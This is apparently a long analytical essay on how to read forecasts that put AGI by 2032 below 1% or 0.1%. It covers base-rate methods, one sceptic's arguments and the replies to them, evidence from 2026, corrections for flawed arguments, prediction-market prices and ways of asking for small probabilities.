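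If the risk of war is constant, even a completely calm period since 2023 would raise the chance of avoiding a delay from war only from 70% to about 75%. The case for expecting deliberate delay has, if anything, grown stronger since employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*.

Suppose these changes justify probabilities of 90% for algorithms and 40% for running costs, and the other probabilities stay the same. The product rises to 1.5%, which is no longer "under 1%" but is still far below what most forecasters would say. Even strong progress in software therefore can't settle the dispute if we keep the essay's structure.

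### Other estimates from the same contest

The judges' range of 10% to 45% is the fairest comparison because the essay uses their definition, though with a stricter reading of scale. To accept 0.4%, the most sceptical judge would have had to cut the odds from 1:9 to 1:249, a factor of about 28, and the most optimistic would have had to cut them by a factor of about 200.

Another entry put AGI by 2043 at about 14%, with a low case of 7% and a high case of 21%. Its definition was looser, since either lasting world economic growth of about 6% a year or a 40% fall in employment in a large sector would count. The entry started from a weighted average of four earlier estimates, 24.8%, and adjusted it for things that might help or hinder AI. Several of the hindrances resemble those in the ten-factor essay, including recessions and robots that handle objects badly. But the entry treated a recession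 as making AGI less likely, not as ruling it out, and the adjustments together lowered the starting figure by less than half.

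## Low estimates reached from base rates and from limits of current AI

A forecaster can reach a low estimate without listing everything AGI requires, either by looking at how long people have tried to build it without success or by arguing that current AI lacks something essential that nobody knows how to supply. The record of failure supports a low estimate but not an extremely low one, so anyone who gives AGI a 0.1% chance of arriving within seven years is relying mostly on the argument about current AI.

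### Seventy years without AGI

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. The same reasoning works for AGI. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance *p* of producing it, and that before anyone tried, every value of *p* from 0 to 1 was equally plausible. For a given *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), and for *n* + *m* failures it is 1/(*n* + *m* + 1). Dividing the second average by the first gives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), the chance that *m* more years fail after *n* have failed already. The chance of AGI within those *m* years is therefore

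*m*/(*n* + *m* + 1)

Researchers usually date the field of AI from a meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956. That made 70 years without AGI by the end of 2025, so the chance for the seven years from 2026 to 2032 is 7/78, or about 9%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, objects that the starting assumption is far too optimistic. In 1956 it would have implied a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, and ambitious research projects almost never go that fast. The ten-year figure also depends on an arbitrary unit, since counting in months instead of years raises it to 99%. (After 70 years of failure the unit hardly matters. Counting in months gives 9.1% for 2026 to 2032 instead of 9.0%.)

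Davidson keeps the method but starts from a lower first-year chance, which he estimates from how other ambitious projects have fared. He calls the results "semi-informative priors", because they use these rough comparisons and almost nothing about how AI works. If the first-year chance is 1/*N*, the simplest version of his formula is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), and Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. For the same seven years it gives:

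| Chance of AGI in the first year, as seen in 1956 | Chance of AGI in 2026–2032 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 9.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.0% |
| 1 in 300 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.65% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 0.23% |
| 1 in 6,900 | 0.10% |

Davidson favours a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central value. He thinks anything below 1 in 3,000 would be hard to justify, and even 1 in 3,000 gives more than 0.2%. To get 0.1%, a forecaster in 1956 would have had to think there was a 50% chance that AGI would take more than about 6,900 years.

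The first-year chance depends heavily on what AGI is compared with. Davidson lists eleven achievements of science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. An optimistic reading of such successes suggests 1 in 50. But a list of successes leaves out the failures, and his more cautious reading gives 1 in 300. He also counts two inventions in all of history that transformed work and society, and if AGI belongs with them, the chance should be below 1 in 130. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he finds them the least informative comparison.

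Moving the start date usually changes the estimate less. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, Davidson gets 4.2% for AGI by 2036 if serious attempts began in 1956, and 4.8% if they began in 2000, around when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable. A much earlier date matters more. If the count starts around 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, Laplace's rule gives almost exactly 0.1% for 2026 to 2032. But this treats a year in 5000 BC as being as serious an attempt at AGI as a year today. When Davidson weights years by technological progress, all the time before 1956 counts for only 139 modern years. With the 1 in 300 starting point, that gives about 1.4% for 2026 to 2032, not far below the 1.9% in the table.

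Calendar years may be the wrong thing to count, because research effort and computing power have grown so quickly. With his central inputs, Davidson gets 4% by 2036 when he counts years, 8% when he counts researchers' work, and 15% when he counts the computing power used for the largest AI systems. He gives each count 30% of the initial weight, reserves 10% for AGI being impossible, and arrives at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. Karnofsky starts from this estimate when he asks how much proof a forecast needs.

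A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, calls the method useless, arguing that the "first trial" of AGI isn't a clear-cut event with a sensible probability. Davidson concedes that research isn't literally a series of identical attempts. He also tried models in which several steps must succeed in sequence, and after a few decades they gave yearly probabilities within a factor of two of his original ones. But this agreement holds only for someone who has no idea how many steps remain, and sceptics think they have some idea.

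If the yearly chance of AGI, *h*, is constant, a 0.1% chance over seven years means that 1 − (1 − *h*)⁷ = 0.001, so *h* is about 0.014%, or 1 in 7,000. Laplace's rule gives 1 in 72 for 2026 alone, about a hundred times higher, and Davidson's central choice gives 1 in 370, about 19 times higher. At 0.014% a year, the chance of AGI would take almost 5,000 years to reach 50%. A sceptic who expects AGI within a century or two must therefore think that the yearly chance is far lower now than it will be later. Facts about today's systems might support that view, but seventy years of failure can't. Davidson says his near-term figures are too high because they ignore how far the best AI of 2021 was from AGI.

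### The argument from how AI learns

Bouchard (2025), who also criticised LEAP's scenario question, makes a detailed case in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely* that the chance of AGI within seven years is well under 0.1%. She is more than 95% confident in that figure, and considers AGI by then less likely than Jill Stein, a minor-party candidate, winning the US presidency in 2028. Under her demanding definition, AGI must learn from as few examples as people do and match them in reliability, in handling unfamiliar problems and in coming up with new ideas.

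She mainly criticizes large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, which she thinks learn far too inefficiently. Her November 2025 follow-up, *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, illustrates this inefficiency with AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar first imitated a large collection of human games, then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard assumes that a human professional has practiced for 23 years, the equivalent of playing 16 hours a day from birth to age 35. Even with this deliberate exaggeration, people learn the game more than 2,500 times faster than AlphaStar. People also keep learning, and some top players suspect that AlphaStar stopped climbing the rankings because opponents who met it repeatedly worked out how to beat it.

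In her view, more data and computing can't make up the difference. Some skills, such as psychotherapy or negotiating behind closed doors, leave hardly any records to learn from, and AI learns much less from video than from text. She also cites the philosopher Toby Ord on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. He calculated that expanding this training for LLMs by the same factor as companies already had would take five times the electricity the world generates in a year.

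Bouchard thinks benchmarks hide these weaknesses. Software has to be able to grade the answers, which rules out most intellectual work, and designers have little reason to publish a test on which every model scores near zero. She prefers evidence from real jobs, which in 2025 was discouraging. In one study, programmers were 19% less productive with an AI assistant. She also distrusts new predictions because past ones have failed, such as the one that AI would replace radiologists by 2021.

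If LLMs can't become AGI, AGI will have to come from some other approach. Bouchard accepts that such an approach will come eventually, but thinks it is extremely unlikely to go from conception to a working AGI in seven years.

### What the commenters objected to

The forecaster Nuño Sempere replied that the standard was too high, since AI could automate all human labour while learning less efficiently than people. Another participant added that AI is so much faster and cheaper than people that it doesn't need to be as good as them at many things. Bouchard answered that unfamiliar situations come up all the time and had held AI back even in driving, which is routine work compared with science or management.

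Sempere's point weakens the AlphaStar comparison. A company can copy a trained system as often as it likes, whereas a professional's practice helps only that professional, so 60,000 years of simulated play might be worth paying for once. But this works only where someone can simulate the task and the task stays much the same, which rules out a job that changes every few weeks.

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, agreed with Bouchard that LLMs won't become AGI but objected to her claim about what comes after them. In 2018 LLMs were an obscure idea from a paper or two, and seven years later they could pass almost any written exam. A new approach would also start with far more computing power and better software tools. Byrnes would start with a probability of around 50% that an idea goes from obscure papers to AGI in seven years or less, and he pointed out that the right idea might already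 be ten years old. He could have accepted "under 20%" but saw no way to justify "under 0.1%".

Bouchard replied that after those seven years LLMs still weren't AGI. She added that backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, was invented in 1970 and took 41 years to achieve its breakthrough in image recognition. Titotal, who had worked out the error in LEAP's report, doubted that tools built for LLMs would suit a different approach, but Byrnes thought some would.

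In the exchange, Bouchard said that she had no number for how likely a new approach was to become AGI within seven years, and that the chance of the right idea existing already was "basically unknowable". If the chance that the idea exists is 10%, its chance of becoming AGI by 2032 has to be under 1% for this route alone to contribute less than 0.1% to the probability of AGI by then. Because Bouchard couldn't estimate either chance, she had no basis for saying that their product is below 0.1%.

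Her argument about hardware doesn't close the gap. She reasons that if AGI needs as much computing as a brain, most researchers with a new idea couldn't afford to test it. She mentions a common estimate that the brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly what one of the world's top supercomputers can do. (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used a figure at least a hundred times higher.) But she accepts that nobody knows the true requirement, and Byrnes believes the brain needs much less computing than today's LLMs.

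### The claims against the events of 2026

In her follow-up, Bouchard asked why LLMs had never produced a single correct and novel idea in any academic field. In the earlier discussion, she had said that if someone told a model to read the mathematical literature and come up with new proofs, and it did, she would count that as a novel idea. At the time she thought mathematicians were using LLMs as a search engine and finding the proofs themselves.

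That changed within a year. In February 2026 a model from OpenAI attempted ten research problems, with some human help. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) judges at least five of the proofs likely to be correct and withdraws its early confidence in another. In August the company announced ten new results from an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. People wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then turned each argument into a proof that a computer could check.

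The October release was much larger. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the 722 papers fell into 372 groups and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem. OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026).

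People still supplied the problems, whereas Bouchard's wording would have had the model choose them. But her complaint was that people had been coming up with the proofs, and in October the model came up with them. The claim that LLMs can't produce a correct new idea is false, at least in mathematics, even without counting the Riemann hypothesis.

Her claim that AI agents weren't improving quickly has proved wrong for software, where agents now often finish a day's work. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, whom she quotes to support her doubts about driverless cars, called agents "slop" in October 2025. Two months later he was calling them "alien tools", according to Wiblin (2026) in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*

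Outside software, her doubts have held up better. Wiblin finds the evidence of acceleration less decisive than it first looks, because models still struggle with complex real-world tasks. In one test of this, AI managers run a real café and a shop, and have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He counts the gap between clean and messy work among the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

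The record of driverless cars supports both sides. In the discussion, Bouchard put little weight on safety figures, since a parked car is perfectly safe. She argued that driverless cars worked only in restricted areas and with a lot of human support, and that a competent system would already have automated driving on a large scale. But half a million Waymo rides a week is substantial automation, even if it is a tiny share of all driving. According to Fortune, Waymo's low injury rate is based on more than 270 million driverless miles, so a lack of data is no longer a good reason to dismiss it.

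However, the events behind California's freeway ban were the kind of failure in unfamiliar situations that she described. Waymo cars entered a construction closure, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so the incident wouldn't show up in its injury statistics. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, while its cars kept running on city streets. Sempere was right that AI can automate a lot of driving without handling surprises as people do, but surprises still limit where it can drive, as Bouchard argued.

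Her claim about learning efficiency stands, because none of these results shows a model mastering a new skill from as few examples as a person needs. Her criticism of benchmarks also partly holds, since the clearest successes came in code and mathematics, where software can check the answers. The argument about scaling is harder to judge. Models improved a great deal in 2026 without anyone multiplying the world's electricity supply, so progress can't have depended on repeating the expansion Ord considered. Progress could still slow if the other sources of improvement run out.

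### How far a failed premise moves the estimate

How much a single advance in AI raises a low estimate depends on how the estimate's premises combine. Suppose AGI by 2032 requires AI to gain four abilities: producing new ideas, working as an agent, coping with change and learning from few examples. If AI has an 18% chance of gaining each one in time, independently of the others, the chance that it gains all four is about 0.1%. Once AI has gained the first, the chance rises to about 0.6%, which is almost six times higher but still very low.

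Bouchard doesn't treat the obstacles as independent, though. She attributes most LLM errors to weak generalisation, meaning that LLMs can hardly go beyond their training data. New proofs are evidence against this diagnosis, so the other obstacles should look easier too. If the remaining three each have a 40% chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all three is 6.4%.

She could answer that proofs need less generalisation than she thought, because a model can try many approaches and check each one. That would be reasonable, and it would leave her estimate mostly unchanged. But it would also mean that the lack of new ideas in 2025 was weaker evidence against AGI than she had assumed.

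Bouchard said that significant improvement in the areas where AI was weak would be a reason to think AGI is closer, but her published estimates have so far gone down. In the follow-up, she wrote that her best guess for AGI by the end of 2032 might be below 1 in 10,000, and she later added an estimate of well under 0.02% by the end of 2034. By May 2026, she had put the chance of AGI within the next decade at "much less than 0.01%" in a comment on her forum profile, citing unsolved research problems. All these estimates predate the mathematical results of August and October.

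### What other sceptical researchers expect

At the end of 2026, a sceptic can accept that LLMs can discover things. A stronger argument than denying this is that LLMs do most of their learning before anyone uses them, while a person in a new job keeps learning from a handful of serious mistakes. No amount of success on well-defined problems would fix that, and doing so may require a different kind of system.

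Turing Award winners Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton are both trying to build AGI, and each published a research plan in 2022. Two years later, LeCun expected his plan to take at least a decade, and probably much longer, to reach human-level AI. Sutton gave a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030, which may not mean having built it. Bouchard treats both statements as goals, and therefore as probably too optimistic. Byrnes replied that inventors can also be too pessimistic, citing Wilbur Wright, who once thought flight was fifty years away and flew two years later.

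Others who share her doubts about LLMs expect AGI fairly soon. François Chollet, whose examples of brittle reasoning she recommends, has shortened his forecast from about ten years to about five. Byrnes's median is only somewhat later than 2032. The AAAI survey she cites doesn't make up for the lack of near-zero estimates. In that survey, 76% called success through scaling unlikely, but many of them might still give it a 10% chance, as a commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* noted.

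LeCun comes closest to her position because his date, a decade from 2024, falls after 2032, but he attached no probability to it. His and Sutton's arguments against LLMs are a good reason to go below Laplace's 9%. An estimate of 0.1% also requires confidence that no other approach will succeed in time, and each of them is working on one.

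## What a probability near zero can mean

People who give a figure as exact as a 0.1% chance of AGI by 2032 can mean quite different things by it. Some mean that about one in a thousand claims like this would come true. Others mean "practically no chance", or that no system could meet their definition of AGI in time, or that AGI won't arrive if their argument is right. The price of a bet on AGI can also be near zero for reasons that have little to do with anyone's beliefs.

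### A frequency, or a way of saying "no"

Checking 0.1% as a literal frequency would take a record of a thousand or more similar forecasts. Hardly anyone has such a record, so it is more practical to ask for comparisons. Someone who means the figure literally should be able to name an event slightly more likely than AGI and another slightly less likely, and should disagree with anyone who says 1%. Bouchard's comparison with Jill Stein winning the presidency is one example, though she noted that it works only if the listener shares her sense of how likely a Stein win is.

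In the same discussion, Bouchard compared guessing a probability to rating a first date seven out of ten. The number conveys an impression, and nobody expects every date of that quality to get exactly a seven. If she meant 0.1% in the same way, the difference between 0.1% and 0.3% doesn't mean much.

Even trained forecasters round small probabilities to zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* finds that exact zeros made up between 3% and 6% of each of four sets of XPT forecasts about human extinction, and that superforecasters gave at least two thirds of these zeros. Most of the forecasters who gave zeros were probably rounding, like the AI researchers who typed 0% in their survey.

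The word "low" covers an even wider range than the numbers do. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist, but when the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no and suggested maybe 15%.

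A very low figure can also stand for a decision not to prepare. Whether that decision is sensible depends on the stakes as well as the probability. If a company can spend $1 million to avoid a loss of $500 million, the spending pays off at any probability above 0.2%. The company should prepare at 1% but not at 0.1%, so an estimate of "under 1%" is too imprecise for it to decide. Byrnes told Bouchard that a threat could be worth working on at 10%, 1%, and sometimes less. Bouchard answered that her essay was only about how likely AGI was by 2032, and that the case for preparing was a separate question.

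Arguments for acting on very small probabilities of very large losses face an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If any tiny chance of a big enough disaster justifies action, someone can justify almost any demand by describing a bigger disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which defends acting on small risks when the stakes are high, replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That reply won't persuade a sceptic who puts the probability of AGI at 0.01%. One can test whether "under 1%" is an estimate or a decision not to prepare by asking what probability would be high enough to start preparing. Someone who answers 5% has no practical reason to work out whether the chance is 0.9% or 0.01%, and probably hasn't.

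### A definition that nobody could meet in time

Some estimates are low mainly because of how the forecaster defines AGI. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 30% chance of being able to do all desk work by the end of 2031. Her definition of AGI also requires tens of millions of working robots, and she gives that a 1% chance even if AI can do all desk work. Her probability of AGI by that date is then 0.3%. This puts her among the sceptics, even though a machine that runs companies and does research might surprise her less than it would most people.

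Relaxing the definition one requirement at a time can show which requirements make an estimate low. If a forecaster's estimate jumps when robots become optional, the robot requirement was keeping it low. The estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders similarly rises from 0.4% to 9% under a looser definition. Bouchard's estimate probably wouldn't change as much, because she thinks any system would need the abilities she stresses, such as learning from few examples, to do people's work.

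### If the argument is wrong

Anyone who reaches a low probability by argument has to consider that the argument may be mistaken. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from an imaginary report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The report can only give the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. A reader should also allow for a hidden flaw:

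P = P(argument sound) × *p* + P(argument unsound) × *q*

Here *p* is the probability of the event if the argument is sound, and *q* is its probability if the argument is unsound. Suppose the report has only a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is unsound. The second term is then one in a million. The reader's probability should be about a thousand times the report's, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

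Serious flaws in published papers are common enough to matter. Ord et al. cite an analysis of biomedical papers that estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. This is a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

Ord and colleagues separate errors in the underlying theory, in the model built from it, and in the calculations. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because the physics of his day didn't include radioactive decay, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of a 1954 nuclear test had the right theory, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one program used imperial units and another used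 metric.

Arguments about AGI can fail in all these ways, though not equally often. Other people can check a multiplication in minutes, but it is much harder to check a theory of what intelligence requires, or to be sure that a model includes every route to AGI.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, makes the same point about an election. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), he imagines a statistical model that gives the incumbent a one-in-a-billion chance of losing. He would be much less sure of the result, because programmers make mistakes and staff mix up candidates' names more often than once in a billion.

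Alexander argues that people need information to move away from their starting probability, which is 50% for an election with no other information. If the information turns out to be worthless, they should go back towards 50%. This is his answer to the objection that a flawed model is as likely to be too cautious as too confident. He adds that someone who is 99% sure an argument is sound can use it to lower a probability by at most a factor of about 100, however extreme the argument's own figure is.

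### The formula applied to "under 0.1%"

Suppose Bouchard's 95% confidence in "under 0.1%" is the chance that her argument is sound, and that AGI by 2032 would have a 10% chance if it isn't. Then

P = 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10% ≈ 0.6%

This is six times her upper limit, and more than four fifths of it comes from the 5% chance that she is wrong. A stronger conclusion from the same argument would barely lower the total, which would still be 0.5% even if AGI were impossible whenever the argument was sound.

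The 10% is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps *p* at 0.1% and varies the other two numbers. Its lowest value of *q*, 1.9%, is what Davidson's central base rate gives for 2026 to 2032.

| Chance that the argument is sound | *q* = 1.9% | *q* = 10% | *q* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| 95% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

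So the correction may only double the estimate or may multiply it by sixty, depending largely on how the argument fails. If Bouchard overestimated how much electricity further training needs, AGI might still be far off for her other reasons. But if LLMs can generalise well beyond their training data, her main reason for expecting a long wait is wrong, and 30% would be easier to defend.

The case of one particle collider shows how small *q* can be. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York began work, physicists had put the chance of one kind of planet-destroying accident below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, and Ord and colleagues calculate that an error rate of only 1 in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of a flaw somewhere. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the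 Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Correcting for this lowered the estimate to less than one in a trillion per year, so as far as anyone can tell, the conclusion was right even though the argument was unsound.

More arguments can help if each would be enough without the others. Two independent arguments that are each 90% reliable both fail only 1% of the time. A later study of the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons not to fear black holes. They should decay at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, and similar charged black holes from space would have stopped inside the Earth and destroyed it long ago if they were dangerous. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to swallow the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars that still exist.

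Bouchard has several reasons for thinking that LLMs won't become AGI, and they support one another in this way. But she also needs the claim that no other approach will produce AGI by 2032, and she told Byrnes that she was basing it on an intuition from watching progress in AI. More arguments against LLMs can't make up for a weakness in that claim.

### Doubts about the correction

The published figure may already allow for mistakes. A careful forecaster might have reached 0.001% by argument and raised it to 0.1% because she could be wrong. Raising it again would count the same doubt twice. *In defence of epistemic modesty* distinguishes a person's credence "by my lights" from the one they hold after considering what other informed people think. For example, someone might say 80% on her own judgement but 60% after considering her peers' views. The paper recommends usually publishing the first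 number, because other people can then combine it with their own without counting anyone's opinion twice. That is good advice for a group that pools its estimates, but a reader who mistakes the first number for the second will think the forecaster is more certain than she is.

The phrase "95% confident" doesn't show which one a forecaster means. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* criticizes the use of "confidence" for several different things, including the quality of the data and the chance that a statement is true. Bouchard might mean that her argument has a 95% chance of being sound, or that she has a 95% chance of still saying "under 0.1%" after further thought.

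If she means that the right figure has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, her overall probability is a weighted average of the cases where it is and the cases where it isn't. For that average to stay below 0.1%, AGI can have at most a 2% chance in the remaining 5% of cases, even if it has no chance in the other 95%. Davidson's central base rate of 1.9% just fits within that limit. Her later suggestion of less than 1 in 10,000, held with the same confidence, would lower the limit to 0.2%, slightly below what follows from the most pessimistic starting point Davidson thought defensible. So her original figure can be consistent as an overall probability, but only if she would base her estimate on little more than the historical record if her argument were wrong.

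Ord and colleagues argue that the correction gives no reason to fear dropping a pencil. Any argument that it's safe might be wrong, but nobody knows of a way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, and the two risks cancel out. Alexander makes a similar exception for lotteries because, as he puts it, nobody has argued the probability down from something higher. If a billion people each hold one ticket, Bob's chance of winning is one in a billion, and misunderstanding the lottery wouldn't make him more likely to win than anyone else.

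The formula therefore inflates the probability of an absurd possibility only if someone chooses an absurdly large *q*. A *q* of a few percent isn't absurd for AGI by 2032, because simple base rates give between 0.2% and 9%, and well-funded companies are trying to build it. A sceptic can still argue for a *q* below 1%, but that takes a second argument, which could also be wrong.

Ord and his co-authors also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should accept the report's estimate of one in a billion, the remaining 10% still gives a probability of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

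When a stated probability is extreme enough, then, the exact number hardly matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist who had studied the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a figure as an overall probability. A probability of 0.1% is not that extreme, because people can be right 99.9% of the time about some kinds of claim. The dispute is over whether seven-year technology forecasts are one of those kinds.

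### Market prices near zero

Prediction market prices are a poor guide to the probability of unlikely events years away. People on these markets trade tickets that pay a dollar if an event happens, and readers often treat the price in cents as a percentage. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a ticket on AGI by the end of 2031 costs 5 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is 0.1%. She can bet against AGI by putting up 95 cents, and she will almost certainly get a dollar back after five years, a return of about 1% a year. If a savings account pays 4%, she would do better to leave her money there than to make the bet.

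At 4% interest, a dollar in five years is worth about 82 cents today, so the trader has no reason to bet against AGI unless the ticket costs more than about 18 cents. A lower price could therefore persist even if every sceptic on the exchange thought AGI had practically no chance. Fees discourage the bet further, since a 1-cent fee takes the whole profit when the ticket costs 1 cent.

The price could also be too low. People who expect money to lose its value after AGI, or who doubt that the exchange would still exist to pay them, will offer less than the probability they assign to AGI would justify.

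The problem is smaller if a bet ends soon or if the exchange pays interest on the money it holds, as some could. Over one month, interest at 4% is only about a third of a cent on the dollar. For a long bet, readers can compare the price with that of a ticket on something extremely unlikely, with the same closing date on the same exchange. If a ticket on the discovery of a living dinosaur also costs 3 cents, a price of 3 cents for AGI is very weak evidence about the probability of AGI.

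### Ignoring small chances, and exaggerating them

People are bad at judging small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023, with the Forecasting Research Institute) summarises decades of research showing that in most situations people treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance at all, but when someone asks them to think about it, they treat it as much more likely than it is. Asking for a forecast can therefore change the belief the question was meant to measure.

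Part of the exaggeration may come from random error. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes an experiment in which the chance of success depended on how long a door stayed open. Participants overestimated small chances of both success and failure. Random error can produce this pattern because an estimate near zero has far more room to be too high than too low. Suppose three people all believe 0.1%, but one answers ten times too low and another ten times too high. Their answers are 0.01%, 0.1% and 1%, and the mean is 0.37%.

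Both tendencies could affect AGI forecasts. A researcher who never thinks about AGI may plan her career as if it had no chance of arriving, then say 2% after a survey has made her imagine it for ten minutes. Neither her plans nor her survey answer is a reliable guide to what she would conclude after careful thought. In much of the laboratory work, "rare" means anything below about 20%, so the findings may not apply to chances as small as one in a thousand.

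### Percentages and odds

In a survey of the public that accompanied the XPT, the organisers asked 912 college graduates, recruited online, for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and for extinction caused by AI it was 2%. The medians in the tournament itself were 1% and 0.38% among superforecasters, and 6% and 3% among experts, so the public seemed to hold much the same views as people who had spent months on the question.

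The organisers then asked people from the same sample the question in a different form. They showed respondents about ten events with known probabilities, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). Respondents then had to complete "1 in X" for each risk. The median was now 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

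| Risk by 2100 | Asked in percent | Asked as "1 in X", with examples | Fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

An answer of 1 in 30 million doesn't show that people really believe that figure. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that when the organisers repeated the exercise without the least likely examples, several respondents chose the lowest number on offer. They may have been using the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely", just as they had used 2% when the question was in percent. Karger wasn't sure how to interpret the answers.

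The survey changed the format and added examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more. Persoskie and Downs (2015) tested both in three experiments, reported in *Experimental tests of risk ladders in the elicitation of perceived likelihood*. Whether people answered as "1 in x" or "x in 100,000" strongly affected their estimates, and showing them the likelihoods of other risks didn't reduce that effect. The comparisons did reduce the most extreme overestimates of rare events, but Persoskie and Downs found no evidence that the comparisons made people's numbers agree better with their answers on other scales.

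The format of a probability also affects how likely an event seems. People tend to see "1 in 12" as more likely than "3 in 36", although the two are equal. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) found that people could picture 1-in-X ratios more easily. Someone who wants to say "hardly any chance" might therefore accept 0.1% but find "1 in 1,000" too high, and write a much larger number after the "1 in".

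This doesn't show that AGI forecasts would fall by the same factor. The questions were about extinction, and as of September 2024 the organisers hadn't tried the second format on superforecasters or experts. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an institute employee expected a smaller effect on both groups, because superforecasters are used to probabilities and most experts already had views. Another commenter pointed out that the effect could be far smaller and still change an estimate a thousandfold.

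### Better ways to ask

Comparisons with familiar events seem more promising when the forecaster knows something about both events. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. He told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. She reasoned that stings probably kill more people because of allergies, and raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. Comparisons with familiar events had instead lowered the public's estimates of extinction. As Karger said, one successful example proves little, and forecasts of AGI have no known answer to check against.

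Researchers can test methods on questions with known answers, then use the best ones for AGI. Karger described a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov in which some ways of asking had produced more accurate low probabilities than others, though it had collected only a few hundred people's forecasts so far. Morris proposes asking whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, and testing forecasters in simulated worlds where the true probabilities are known. A commenter suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, for example between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it down.

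There is some evidence that skilled forecasters can make fine distinctions. In an account published by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman reports that precise numbers improved accuracy most when forecasters were describing very small probabilities. But his example is the difference between 5% and 2%, and forecasters who can tell those apart may not be able to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, which is much harder.

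Until better methods exist, a few questions can clear up most of the ambiguity when someone says that AGI has "under a 1% chance":

- Is that closer to 1 in 200 or 1 in 100,000?
- Which event is slightly more likely than AGI by that date, and which is slightly less likely?
- How would the number change if AGI could be expensive, have no body or remain inside the company that built it?
- Does the number already allow for a mistake in your main argument?
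- If that argument turned out to be wrong, what probability would you give instead?
- How high would the probability have to be before you thought it worth preparing?

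## How low forecasts are scored, and how those about AI have turned out

Once a forecaster has explained what she means by 0.1%, others can check whether her low estimates tend to be right. Nobody can do this for AGI yet, but forecasters have also given low probabilities to narrower achievements in AI, and several of those have now happened.

### Two scoring rules

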